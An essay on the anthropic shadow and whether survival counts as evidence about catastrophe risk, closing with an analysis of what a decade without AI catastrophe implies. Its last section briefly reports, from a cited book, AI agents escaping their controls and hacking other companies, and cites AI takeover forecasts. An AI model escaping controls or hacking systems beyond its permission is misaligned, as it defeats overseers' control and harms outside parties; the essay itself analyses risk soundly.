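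The cancellation does not depend on these particular numbers. For $k$ eruptions in $n$ periods, the chance of survival is $(1-P+PQ)^n$, and the likelihood conditioned on survival is

$$\binom{n}{k}\frac{(PQ)^k(1-P)^{n-k}}{(1-P+PQ)^n}$$

Multiplying the two removes the denominator and leaves the coin-flip formula times $Q^k$, which is constant in $P$.

Thomas describes relying on the conditional likelihood alone as a form of base-rate neglect, and illustrates it with a medical test. Suppose a test misses a disease only 1% of the time and is always negative for healthy people. A negative result is then strong evidence of health. But if 99,900 people in a group of 100,000 have the disease, 999 of them will test negative along with the 100 who are healthy, so someone with a negative result is still 91% likely to be ill. Jack's nine eruptions are like the negative result. They should strongly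 raise his estimate of the rate, but his long survival means that estimate starts very low.

The factor of 5.5 that Ćirković called the overconfidence parameter is therefore correct when Jack already knows $P$ and wants to predict how often he will find eruptions in the past. If somebody told him that $P$ was 1/2, he should expect to find eruptions in only about 1/11 of past periods. But it doesn't follow that he should expect $P$ to be 1/2 if he finds eruptions in 1/11 of them. The difference matters for his forecast, because the chance that life ends in the coming period is about 8% if $P$ is 1/11 and 45% if $P$ is 1/2.

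Thomas disagrees most sharply with Ćirković and colleagues about the case where $Q$ is zero and every eruption is fatal. They said that history then gives no grounds for any confidence. Thomas says that Jack, finding no eruptions, should be confident that they are rare. If the rate were 5% per period, the probability of 99 clean periods in a row would be only 0.6%. At a rate of 1%, it would be 37%. Jack's observed frequency of zero is probably still below the true rate, but only in the way that a frequency of zero heads would be for a coin that had landed tails 99 times in a row. Someone who started by treating all values of $P$ as equally likely would end up with an average estimate of 1 in 101.

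Real observers seldom know $Q$, and nine survivals would give good reason to doubt that it was only 0.1. If Jack began with all values of $Q$ equally likely, the nine survivals would raise his average estimate of it to 10/11. His estimate of $P$ would not change as long as his initial beliefs about $P$ and $Q$ were independent. But if he thought that planets with frequent eruptions also tended to have deadlier ones, evidence that eruptions were survivable would also be evidence that they were infrequent, and would lower his estimate of $P$.

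### From a coin to a supervolcano

A defender of the anthropic shadow can accept the algebra but object that people on Crisford's planet could have looked up and seen green, whereas Jack could never have found a fatal eruption in his past. Thomas replies with a series of cases that starts with an ordinary coin and changes one feature at a time.

Jacob flips a coin many times to learn its chance of landing heads. The more he flips, the more confident he should be that this chance is close to the share of heads he has seen.

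Jacob also has a dog, Gemma, who has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads, but she never barks. As in Crisford's blue sky example, her silence would be less likely after many heads than after few, but Jacob has already counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence. Likewise, Jack's estimate needs no correction merely because each of his eruptions could have ended differently.

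The next case is Jill, who lives on Mars. The Martians have their own line of generations and face no risk of extinction. Jill studies the Earth and learns how often it has had eruptions and that none was fatal. Unlike the barking in Jacob's case, eruptions affect how many people exist. Thomas still thinks Jill should reason as Jacob does. When people know a coin's chance of landing heads, they ordinarily expect heads with that probability, without first working out how many people each result would create. Thomas expects this step to be controversial because SSA and SIA can give different answers when the number of observers varies.

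The last step, from Jill to Jack, isolates the feature that gave the anthropic shadow its name. Jack's existence, unlike Jill's, depended on what happened on Earth. Thomas lets them share as much evidence as possible. Both know how eruptions work, the value of $Q$, the full history of both planets, and that Jack is the current Earthling and Jill the current Martian. Each also knows "I am either Jack or Jill", so the only thing left for Jack to learn is that he is Jack.

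That would change his estimate only if "I am Jack" were more probable under some values of $P$ than under others. But the shared evidence leaves the same two possibilities open whatever $P$ is, and Thomas argues that they are equally likely. Learning which one is true therefore halves the weight of every hypothesis, so if Jill should estimate 1/11, Jack should too.

Thomas denies that Jack, unlike Jill, knows without looking that the Earth has had no fatal eruptions. Jack knows this only because he knows that there are people on Earth today and that he is one of them, and until he learned that, he could have been Jill for all he knew.

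In an online discussion of Thomas's paper in September 2024, Will Howard tried to give a counterexample about decisions instead of beliefs. A player draws balls from a jar, putting each one back. A red ball kills the player and a green one lets the game go on. After many rounds, the player may draw once more or accept a fixed 10% chance of death. Every player who gets that far has seen only green balls, so they will all think the jar is safe and draw again, whatever it contains. Howard thought this showed that the survivors were reasoning badly.

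Howard then simulated the game and withdrew the objection. A small version shows why. Suppose 1,000 players have jars with 20% red balls, and another 1,000 have jars with 1%. After 20 rounds, about 12 of the first group and 818 of the second are still alive. The 12 are making a mistake when they draw again, but across all 830 survivors the chance of drawing red is about 1.3%, well below the fixed 10%. Drawing again is therefore the right policy for a player who doesn't know which jar they have.

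The example also shows that the policy depends on what the players believed at the start, because survival can only shift belief towards a low risk that someone already considered possible. If the players had known at the start that every jar held at least 15% red balls, a long run of green would just be luck, and they should take the fixed 10%.

Another participant, Trammell, compared survival with a dry spell. Suppose you move to a town where it either never rains or rains on half of all days, and you think the two equally likely. After one dry day, the probability that you live in the rainy town falls to 1/3. Trammell also considered a planet that lasts at most two periods and either faces no risk or has an even chance of destruction after the first. If its people find themselves alive in the second period, the probability that they faced the risk is also 1/3. SSA and SIA agree in this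 simple case, but they can give different answers when there are more periods or other planets.

### The two estimates, recalculated

Tegmark and Bostrom, and separately Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, tried to keep the effects of survival out of their estimates. Thomas argues that neither group needed to.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected the simple chance $e^{-\mu t}$ of surviving for $t = 200{,}000$ years by taking it as given that humans had lasted long enough to develop observers. Let $T$ be the lifespan of the species and $S$ the time it takes to develop observers. What we know is that humans are still here after $t$ years and that observers have already appeared. The likelihood of both together is

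$$P(T \ge t \ge S \mid \mu) = P(S \le t \mid T \ge t) \times e^{-\mu t}$$

The first factor is the chance that a species which lasts 200,000 years has developed observers by then. If the danger of extinction does not affect how quickly observers develop, this factor does not depend on $\mu$, so it cancels and leaves the simple likelihood. The evidence then supports a rate of 1 in 100 million per year about a million times more strongly than a rate of 1 in 14,000, the same as before any correction.

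This holds even in the extreme case where observers always take 195,000 years to appear. The corrected calculation excluded those years and kept only the last 5,000. Thomas would include them, because nobody can know without empirical evidence that observers need so long. If biologists and archaeologists discovered that they do, they would also have discovered that humans had avoided extinction for 195,000 years, and a species facing an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 would very rarely survive that long.

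Tegmark and Bostrom took the evolution of observers as given and asked how surprising the Earth's late formation would be. Thomas again uses all the evidence in the model: the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, observers took roughly another 4.5 billion years to appear, and no vacuum decay has reached this region in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. If the times needed for planets and observers to form are independent of the decay rate, their probabilities are constant factors. The only factor that depends on the decay rate is $e^{-13.7/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the average time between catastrophes in billions of years.

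To find the 95% bound, set this equal to 0.05. The result is $\tau = 13.7/\ln 20 \approx 4.57$, which Thomas gives as 4.5. The same formula yields the stricter bounds:

| Confidence | Lower bound on $\tau$ from the Earth's formation date | Lower bound on $\tau$ from survival |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.6 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

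So the attempt to avoid the filter made the universe look nearly twice as dangerous as it does on the full evidence. If the typical neighbourhood were sterilised every 10,000 years, the chance of escaping for 13.7 billion years would be $e^{-1{,}370{,}000}$. On Thomas's view, needing that much luck is an excellent reason to reject the hypothesis.

Kent's objection to the original estimate changes the numbers here but does not invalidate the method. Some dangers can harm a planet only after it has formed. These have had about 4.6 billion years to strike the Earth instead of 13.7 billion, so the 95% bound for them falls to about 1.5 billion years.

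### When does a filter matter?

Survivorship bias is still a real mistake, and Thomas gives two cases that help to identify it. In the first, David wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. He seeks out ten 100-year-olds who follow the diet and finds that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is worthless as evidence, because he could have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. In the second, he picks ten people on the diet at random while they are young, and all of them reach 100, which would be strong evidence for the diet.

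Suppose that 1% of people reach 100 if the diet is healthy and 0.1% if it is not. If David sought out ten centenarians, the fact that they reached 100 does not change the odds that the diet is healthy. If a study instead starts with ten young people and all of them reach 100, those odds are multiplied by 10¹⁰. The ten centenarians may look exactly alike in both studies, and in neither could a centenarian have reported a fatal heart attack.

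A useful test is whether a greater danger would have made you less likely to have any such case to look at. If so, survival is evidence about the danger and belongs in the calculation. If you would have been just as likely to have one, survival is no evidence about the danger, and the likelihood conditioned on survival is the right one to use.

Thomas makes the same point with the fishing net. A net with large holes usually makes the catch uninformative about small fish. But if the angler knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is itself evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone does not determine what she can infer from her catch.

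In the comments under Crisford's post, Jonas Moss described a situation in which the correction would be right. Someone outside the universe promises to show you a world, but discards every world with a green sky until a blue one turns up. You would see a blue sky whatever the rate of catastrophes, so its colour is no evidence about that rate. If the world you saw had a record like Jack's, with nine catastrophes in 99 periods and a one in ten chance of the sky staying blue after each, you should estimate $P$ at 1/2. Moss first used this example to defend the anthropic shadow and later withdrew the argument. Crisford replied that sampling worlds until one has a blue sky is very different from having a single world whose sky might have turned green.

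Under this test, Jack would still need to correct for ordinary filters such as erosion, but not for the fact that he is alive. If erosion had destroyed the traces of half the eruptions, he would find four or five instead of nine, and his estimate of $P$ would be about half what it should be.

Humanity's record does not exactly fit either of David's studies. Nobody chose the Earth when it was young and followed it, or searched the galaxy for planets with people on them. Jill's position is closest to the study that began with young people, because she would have been watching the Earth whatever happened to it. Thomas's argument depends on Jack having the same relevant evidence as Jill. Someone who rejects that assumption will say Jack is more like a centenarian whom David sought out, since he could not have asked the question on a dead planet.

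In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) take a position closer to Thomas's on the abundance of life in the universe. They recommend conditioning on all of a reasoner's evidence while allowing that the evidence could have been different. They find that the choice of reference class does not affect their substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough.

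## Can survival be evidence if we could not have observed anything else?

The full calculation removes the anthropic shadow only if people may treat their own survival as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom denied that they could. In the *Nature* version of their argument, which Thomas quotes, they objected that observers are "precluded from noting anything other than that their own species has survived". This objection relies on the general principle that an observation somebody was bound to make is no evidence for anything. Philosophers have tested this principle mostly on a story about a prisoner.

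### The firing squad

In a story John Leslie introduced in 1989, a firing squad takes aim at a prisoner and fires, and the prisoner finds that he is still alive. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, has him choose between two hypotheses, that the shooters missed on purpose or that they fired at random in his general direction.

Suppose that random shots would all miss the prisoner one time in 1,000, and that he had thought a deliberate miss only 1% likely. His survival is then about a thousand times more probable if the squad meant to miss than if it fired at random. The odds of a deliberate miss rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, which is a probability of about 91%.

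The philosopher Elliott Sober at first rejected this answer. He was attacking the fine-tuning argument, which holds that the constants of physics suit life so well that a designer probably chose them. He thought that both this argument and the prisoner's reasoning ignored a selection effect like that of a coarse fishing net. A dead prisoner observes nothing, so Sober argued that the prisoner has to calculate his likelihoods assuming he is alive. He is then certain to find himself alive whatever the squad intended, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probability of a deliberate miss stays at 1%.

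A guard watching from the wall could have seen the prisoner die, so the guard can use the survival as evidence and arrive at 91%. The guard and the prisoner could then discuss the shooting, agree on every fact about it, and still disagree about what the squad intended. Kotzen counts this disagreement against the principle. Thomas denied that there was any such disagreement between Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars.

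In *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005), Jonathan Weisberg replied that Sober had used the wrong background information. The prisoner knows before the shots that if he dies, he will observe nothing. He should take this selection effect into account, but it is equally true whether the squad shoots to miss or at random, and it does not imply that he survives. Taking it as given therefore leaves the two likelihoods at 1 and 1 in 1,000. Sober had also taken as given that the prisoner survived, which is what the two hypotheses are meant to explain.

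Kotzen thinks that anyone who treats facts about the process of observation as background knowledge will have trouble knowing where to stop. If a net fine enough to hold small fish brings up a large one, that is some evidence that the pond holds mostly large fish. But "the net brought up a large fish" is also a fact about how the observation came about. If that fact is treated as background knowledge too, the catch becomes certain on every hypothesis, and by the same reasoning no observation can be evidence for anything.

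The method Thomas used for the supervolcano leaves everything in the evidence, so there is no need to decide what to exclude. The prisoner's evidence therefore includes his survival, and his total evidence is a thousand times more probable if the squad meant to miss.

### Does it matter who was there before the danger?

By 2009 Sober had accepted that the prisoner learns something from surviving, but he still rejected the fine-tuning argument because the timing is different. The prisoner was alive before the squad fired, which did not guarantee that he would be alive afterwards, whereas nobody was alive before the constants of physics took their values. Sober noted that if chance could switch the constants from one moment to the next between values that permit life and values that don't, the continued existence of life would arguably favour design.

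By Sober's distinction, living through the Cold War is like living through the volley. Humans already existed when nuclear weapons arrived, so their survival is evidence that the danger was lower than it might have been. The same would hold for years of living with AI. Asteroids and eruptions in the distant past could have prevented humans from ever existing, so their absence would not be evidence of how likely they were. An anthropic shadow could then still distort estimates of ancient natural risks, but not of the risks that people have created since.

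The split is hard to maintain, though. Suppose one person was born in 1950, before the most dangerous years of the Cold War, and another in 1995, after them. If people may count only the dangers that arose after they were born, these two could have to draw different conclusions from the same history book.

Kotzen imagines that, just after the egg that became you was fertilised, doctors put it in a dish and then either stored it with great care or threw it around the laboratory in a way that would very probably have damaged it. You were not yet an observer, and you could never have observed that the egg was destroyed. Yet your existence seems to be good evidence that the doctors were careful. Kotzen admits that a defender of the principle can reject this intuition, but finds it very implausible that a person's existence could never be evidence for anything. The example is closer to the Earth's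 history than the constants of physics are, because the egg existed before the danger, just as the Earth existed before the asteroids.

Sober has since moved away from treating a selection effect as either present or absent. In *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects* (2019), William Roche and Sober compare two ways of making an observation by how well the possible results of each would distinguish the hypotheses. In their account, a selection effect is the change in this power to distinguish hypotheses from one way to the other, so it comes in degrees. The net that held short fish one tenth as readily as long ones would be an intermediate case.

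### Two guns

The prisoner's story relies on intuition, and people's intuitions about it differ. *Against Anthropic Shadow* turns the dispute into a choice with consequences. Crisford imagines a game of Russian roulette with two guns that look the same. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. You must then play a second round, but you may switch guns first.

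If survival is no evidence, the two guns are still equally likely to be the dangerous one, and you have no reason to prefer either. But compare the two policies over both rounds:

- A player who keeps the gun survives with probability ½ × (0.999² + 0.001²), or about 49.9%.
- A player who switches must face each gun once, and survives with probability 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.1%.

Of a million players who keep their guns, about 499,000 will be alive at the end, compared with about 1,000 of a million who switch. An outside bettor would back the keepers, and players would also choose to keep their guns if they had to choose a policy before the first shot. A player who plans to ignore survival as evidence would therefore benefit from committing beforehand not to act on that view.

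Crisford also gives a planetary version. Suppose we knew that one of two planets in the solar system had catastrophes far more often than the other, but we didn't know which one. We evolved on one of them and find few catastrophes in its past. Someone who corrected for an anthropic shadow might see no reason to stay, and might move everyone to the more dangerous planet.

Jonas Moss had defended the shadow in the comments under the post by distinguishing two likelihoods. From a "bird's-eye view", an observer sees every history, including those that end badly. From a "worm's-eye view", the observer sees only histories that contain living observers. Thomas later blamed the worm's-eye likelihood, which is conditioned on survival, for the shadow. It is 1 for both guns, because a surviving player is certain to have survived. Moss accepted that result and found it obvious. Moss argued that nobody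 should trust intuition about probability, because it misleads people so badly in puzzles such as the Monty Hall problem.

Crisford replied with the calculation for two rounds, and Moss conceded. From the worm's-eye view, the probability of dying is zero in the next round as well as the last, so there is no way to think about future danger. A player who takes this view and wants to survive the second round has to treat death as impossible when working out which gun it is, then as possible when choosing a gun. Moss called this incoherent and later added a note to the original comment withdrawing its arguments, though still "uncomfortable pretending we could have observed non-existence".

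Moss also attributed the appeal of the worm's-eye view to people wanting their probabilities to add up to 1. Before the game, the chance of picking the safe gun and surviving one round is 0.4995, and the chance of picking the dangerous gun and surviving is 0.0005. These add up to only 0.5, since half of all players die. Dividing both by 0.5 makes them add up to 1 and gives a survivor 99.9% confidence in the safe gun. The worm's-eye likelihood instead rescales the chance of survival separately for each gun, which makes both chances 1 and removes the difference between them.

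Crisford acknowledges that the game with the guns does not prove the conditional way of assigning probabilities wrong, only that another way is better for making decisions. But people who estimate the risk of a catastrophe usually want to use the estimate to make a decision.

Crisford's other objection comes from cosmology. If our existence is never surprising, then nobody needs a large number of planets to explain why one of them suits life, and the life-permitting values of the physical constants are no evidence for a multiverse. Most people who use anthropic reasoning think these values are evidence for one, so they cannot consistently hold that existence needs no explanation. Moss replied that fine-tuning might be different enough to need its own analysis.

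### What the two rules imply about the Cold War

SSA and SIA are precise enough to apply directly to such cases. The researcher Jessica Taylor applied both rules to a small model and found that neither supports the common argument that surviving the Cold War proves nothing. People who make this argument reason that even if the Cold War had killed everyone in 99 out of 100 possible worlds, we would still find ourselves in the hundredth.

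The model has one inhabited planet, where a Cold War may or may not happen. Humanity's chance of surviving such a war is 1% if the extinction risk is high and 90% if it is low. These numbers are only illustrative. The four combinations of high or low risk and war or no war are equally likely. A billion people live before the time of the possible war, and another billion live after it unless a war has killed everyone.

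Now suppose you learn that a Cold War took place and that you live after it.

| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this level of risk and a Cold War | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that humanity survives the war | 1% | 90% |
| SSA: chance that a random person in a random world is in your position | 0.125% | 11.25% |
| SIA: expected number of people in your position | 2.5 million | 225 million |

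The SSA figures are the product of the first two rows, halved because half the people in a surviving world live after the war. The SIA figures are the same product multiplied by a billion. Both give odds of 90 to 1 that the risk was low, so the probability that it was high falls to about 1.1%.

The rules do disagree before you learn anything about the war. Under SSA, the probability of high risk is 50%, the same as in the set-up. Under SIA, it is about 44%, because high-risk worlds contain fewer people on average. The rules agree once you know that humanity survived, because every world that fits your evidence then has exactly two billion people.

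The model assumes that a war is either harmless or fatal to everyone. A real nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, so if the risk had been high, many people living after the Cold War would have had such a war in their past. The absence of one in our past is separate evidence for a lower risk. A selection effect cannot explain that absence, because people would have been alive to observe the aftermath.

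### Many planets at the same stage of history

In replies to Taylor and to a discussion of Thomas's paper, one reader described a case in which the anthropic shadow returns. Suppose the universe has 100 inhabited planets, each of which goes through a Cold War, and the risk is either high on all of them or low on all of them. One planet survives if the risk is high, and 90 survive if it is low. People are living after a Cold War in both cases, so SSA no longer rules out either world for being empty.

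The answer now depends on the reference class. If it includes everybody, people who live after the war make up 1/101 of it when the risk is high and 90/190 when the risk is low, so the odds are about 48 to 1 for low risk. If it includes only people who live after the war, everyone in it is in your position whatever the risk, so both likelihoods are 1 and survival is no evidence.

| Case | Odds that the risk was low |
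|---|---|
| One planet, SSA or SIA | 90 to 1 |
| 100 planets, SIA | 90 to 1 |
| 100 planets, SSA, class of everybody | 48 to 1 |
| 100 planets, SSA, class of people after the war | 1 to 1 |

The last row is a complete anthropic shadow, but only if all of its assumptions hold. With only one planet, even the narrow class gives 90 to 1, because a world where the war killed everyone has nobody in the class and drops out of the calculation. The planets must also share a level of risk. If half were dangerous and half were safe, survivors on safe planets would outnumber survivors on dangerous ones by 90 to 1 within a single universe, so a random survivor should expect to be on a safe planet. A shared level of risk makes sense for a danger that depends on the laws of physics, such as vacuum decay, but is less obvious for wars, which depend on how each species behaves.

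The partial shadow in the third row also depends on how wide the class is. If the class contains another 10,000 groups of a billion people whose numbers are unaffected by any Cold War, the odds return to about 89 to 1, because the war hardly changes the total number of people in the class. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Philip Trammell argued that the remaining effect is the doomsday argument under another name. SSA makes worlds with fewer people seem likelier at the start, and this effect fades as people learn how many have lived. It fades more slowly when other planets are included. Crisford likewise describes the result for a wide class as the ordinary estimate plus the doomsday argument.

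So the complete shadow depends on restricting the class to observers at one stage of history, and Crisford sees no principled way to do that. In a simple model, the stage can be "a million years after the start". On real planets, it could be 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after a species developed language. The argument works only if the class includes aliens, and nobody knows how to match their history to ours.

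Crisford also appeals to a standard held by Bostrom, who co-wrote the anthropic shadow paper. Bostrom holds that anthropic reasoning is scientifically respectable only if its conclusions do not depend much on the choice of reference class, and he rejects the doomsday argument because it works only for a very inclusive class. The anthropic shadow fails the same test because it arises only with a very exclusive one. Trammell conceded that such a class would produce a shadow, but he knew of nobody who had argued for using it and did not think that Ćirković and colleagues had done so.

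Taylor also found it odd that, if the class consists of everyone living after the invention of nuclear weapons, surviving the first Cold War would be no evidence about the risk, but surviving a second one would be. A defender could keep narrowing the class as time passes, but then people would learn nothing about the risk no matter how many wars they survived.

Crisford's guns can be adapted to test this class too. Suppose a million players fill a stadium, and a coin toss decides whether they all get dangerous guns or all get safe ones. After one round, about 1,000 players survive if the guns were dangerous and 999,000 if they were safe. Because some players survive in both cases, a player who counts only survivors gives even odds that the guns were dangerous or safe, and has no reason to keep the same type for the second round. But at the start of the game, each player's chance of surviving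 both rounds is 49.9% if they plan to keep the same type and 0.1% if they plan to switch. It is therefore unwise to ignore one's own survival, even when there are many other players or many other planets.

### A weaker shadow

Alexey Turchin still defends the shadow, in a milder form. *A Pin and a Balloon* estimates that in most plausible cases the shadow shortens the Earth's remaining habitable time by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years. Turchin worries more about a possible side effect, which he calls "anthropic fragility". If the Earth has stayed habitable by luck, a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an over-inflated balloon. His main example is runaway warming that would push the average temperature to about 65°C.

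One of three objections Turchin answers is that SIA exactly cancels the shadow, because an observer is unlikely to be in a world where catastrophes kill off most potential observers. He replies that every habitable planet has a baseline level of shadow, comparable to the rate of rare evolutionary steps such as the origin of life. If no habitable planet is much safer than ours, there are no safer worlds for SIA to favour.

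This reply works only if there is other evidence for the baseline. Suppose that sterilising catastrophes strike a planet on average either every 500 million years or every 10 billion years, a difference within Turchin's range. The chance of lasting 4 billion years is $e^{-8}$, or about 1 in 3,000, in the first case, and $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%, in the second. The survival of life on Earth therefore favours the lower rate by about 2,000 to 1. Someone would have to be 99.95% sure of the higher rate beforehand to end up at even odds. Geology or astronomy might conceivably justify that much confidence, but then the case for a high risk would come from that evidence, and the survival of life would still count against it.

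A second objection is that observers also existed in the past, and a wide reference class that includes them weakens the anthropic shadow. Turchin replies that qualified observers appeared only about 50 years ago. A reply to Taylor similarly proposed counting only people who think about anthropic reasoning, most of whom began after the Cold War. This at least gives a reason for choosing a narrow class, since only those people can ask the question. But it does not help the players in the stadium, where every survivor can ask which gun they are holding, and most of those who ignore their survival as evidence die.

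The third objection is the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that climate feedbacks keep the Earth habitable. If so, the Earth's long survival was not luck. Turchin answers that a new kind of event, such as a very fast rise in carbon dioxide, could overwhelm feedbacks that coped with slower changes. This is his best point, and it does not depend on an anthropic shadow. Four billion years of survival is strong evidence about the natural shocks of that period, but much weaker evidence about a shock that has never happened.

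The claim that a catastrophe is overdue needs more support. If disasters strike at a constant rate, a long quiet period does not make another more likely. A balloon, by contrast, becomes more likely to burst as the pressure inside it builds. To show that the climate resembles a balloon, Turchin would need evidence from studying the climate that it has been growing less stable.

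## What do years without an AI catastrophe show about the years ahead?

AI's record is far shorter than the climate's, which spans billions of years. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all*, O'Connell (2026) argues that a decade of warnings has served the industry's hype and its desire for investment. One could also argue more simply from those ten years, without a theory about anyone's motives, that AI probably won't cause a global catastrophe soon because it hasn't caused one so far.

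Ten years without an AI catastrophe is a very small sample, so it is limited evidence about the years ahead. The anthropic shadow is a poor reason to discount those years, because survivors can normally count their survival as evidence, and most global catastrophes would leave survivors anyway.

### What ten clean years exclude

Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance $p$ of happening in every year, independently of the other years. The chance of $n$ clean years in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the risk at which such a run has only a 5% chance, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

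$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, in what statisticians call the "rule of three". The approximation works well for long records, but for ten years it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. So at the usual 95% level, ten years without a catastrophe exclude only annual risks above about 26%. Even if the risk were one in five per year, a decade would pass without a catastrophe 11% of the time. Excluding annual risks above 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

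Some of the most alarming recent forecasts fall below the 26% limit. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, and it would leave a 90% chance of a decade without catastrophe. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year alone at about 10%. Even if the risk had been that high in each of the past ten years, the chance of avoiding a takeover for the whole decade would have been 35%.

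### Starting beliefs

With so little data, the estimate depends mostly on what someone believed beforehand. A beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about an annual risk. Under a convenient version of it, someone who assigns probability $1/m$ to a catastrophe in the first year should, after $n$ years without one, assign probability $1/(m+n)$ to one in the next year.

| Annual risk expected at the start | Annual risk expected after ten clean years |
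|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,010 |

The first row treats every annual risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Ten years without a catastrophe should greatly reassure someone who starts with that assumption, but they hardly affect someone who already thought a catastrophe unlikely in any given year. They also do little to settle disagreements. If two people start with annual risk estimates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, their estimates differ by a factor of 100 at first and still by a factor of about 50 after the ten years.

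A survey of experts could supply a starting probability. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked 1,580 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Over half gave at least 10%. Suppose someone starts at 10% and thinks the disaster, if it comes, is equally likely in any of the next fifty years. After ten years without a disaster, a fifth of that period has passed, and the chance that the disaster still lies ahead is 0.08/0.98, or about 8%. The chance that it happens in the following year is still about 0.2%.

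### If the danger is growing

A constant annual risk is hard to believe in for AI, because the systems of ten years ago could do so much less. Suppose instead that the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that has not yet happened, doubles every year. If next year's hazard is $h$, last year's was $h/2$, the year before's was $h/4$, and so on. The total for the past ten years is

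$$h\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\dots+\frac{1}{1024}\right) = \frac{1023}{1024}\,h$$

Next year is therefore about as dangerous as the past ten years together, and getting through those ten years is no more informative than getting through a single year like the next one. The chance of escaping a total hazard $H$ is $e^{-H}$, so the 95% limit can be recalculated for any rate of growth:

| Hazard in each year compared with the year before | Next-year risks that ten clean years exclude |
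|---|---|
| Half as large | Above 0.15% |
| The same | Above 26% |
| 20% larger | Above 51% |
| 50% larger | Above 78% |
| Twice as large | Above 95% |

Christiano's forecasts describe a hazard that grows at roughly the fastest of these rates. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of a takeover near 50% over three years if AI labs fail to take proactive steps. If the risk is 10% in the first year and the hazard then doubles annually, the three-year risk is 52%. Extending the same curve backwards gives a total risk of only 10% for the past decade. A decade without a takeover would then have been 90% likely on these assumptions and certain if AI were harmless, so it favours the harmless view by only 10 to 9.

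The top row of the table assumes that people are learning to control AI faster than it becomes dangerous. In that case the hazard is falling, and the same ten years are very reassuring. The disagreement is then about whether the hazard is rising or falling, and years without a catastrophe cannot settle that.

Counting uses of AI instead of years doesn't help rule out a catastrophe next year, even though it makes the sample look much larger. Suppose people have given AI systems a trillion tasks without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the risk per task is probably below 3 in a trillion. But if use doubles every year, people will give AI systems roughly another trillion tasks next year. Even if each task is no more dangerous than before, a risk of 3 in a trillion would then mean three expected catastrophes, or about a 95% chance of at least one. So the record again excludes only next-year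 risks above 95%.

### From one model to the next

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. If so, the systems that could cause a catastrophe in the coming years differ from the ones that have been safe so far. Counting generations instead of years gives an even smaller sample. There have been four generations since GPT-2, and four without a catastrophe rule out only risks above 53% per generation.

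Some people who predict extinction would not count even those four as trials. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. If weaker systems could not have killed everyone, humanity would have survived them whether or not smarter ones will be lethal, so its survival so far is not evidence for either side.

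That condition means the past ten years don't count against the prediction, but it also makes the prediction hard to test in time. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and according to the article's full title, the answers will come too late. Still, AI can meet the condition gradually. As AI overtakes people at one task after another without disaster, those who expect a catastrophe should either become less confident or specify which further abilities would make AI lethal.

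The record of older models provides much evidence about newer ones only if the older models could have caused the catastrophe in question. If a model is unable to break into a power company's computers, the fact that it hasn't done so doesn't show how a model with that ability would behave. The record would also be stronger evidence if misbehaviour measured in one generation had repeatedly predicted misbehaviour in the next, as crash data from one version of an aircraft might predict crashes in its successor.

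On the first condition, the evidence from 2026 is mostly unfavourable. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount that Anthropic had found nation-state-level hacking ability in its model Mythos by March, that AI agents at OpenAI began escaping their controls in May, and that these agents started hacking other companies in July. For a catastrophe that requires such abilities, the relevant record is less than a year long, and even a full year without a catastrophe would exclude only annual risks above 95%.

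The evidence on the second condition is mostly testimony, with little measurement. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their most capable internal models can be safely released. These are opinions, but the people who hold them have worked closely with the next generation of models and do not expect the past record to continue.

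A perfect record can also end quickly. Bensinger and colleagues point out that, within a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. At the start of that year, somebody counting past matches would have found only human wins.

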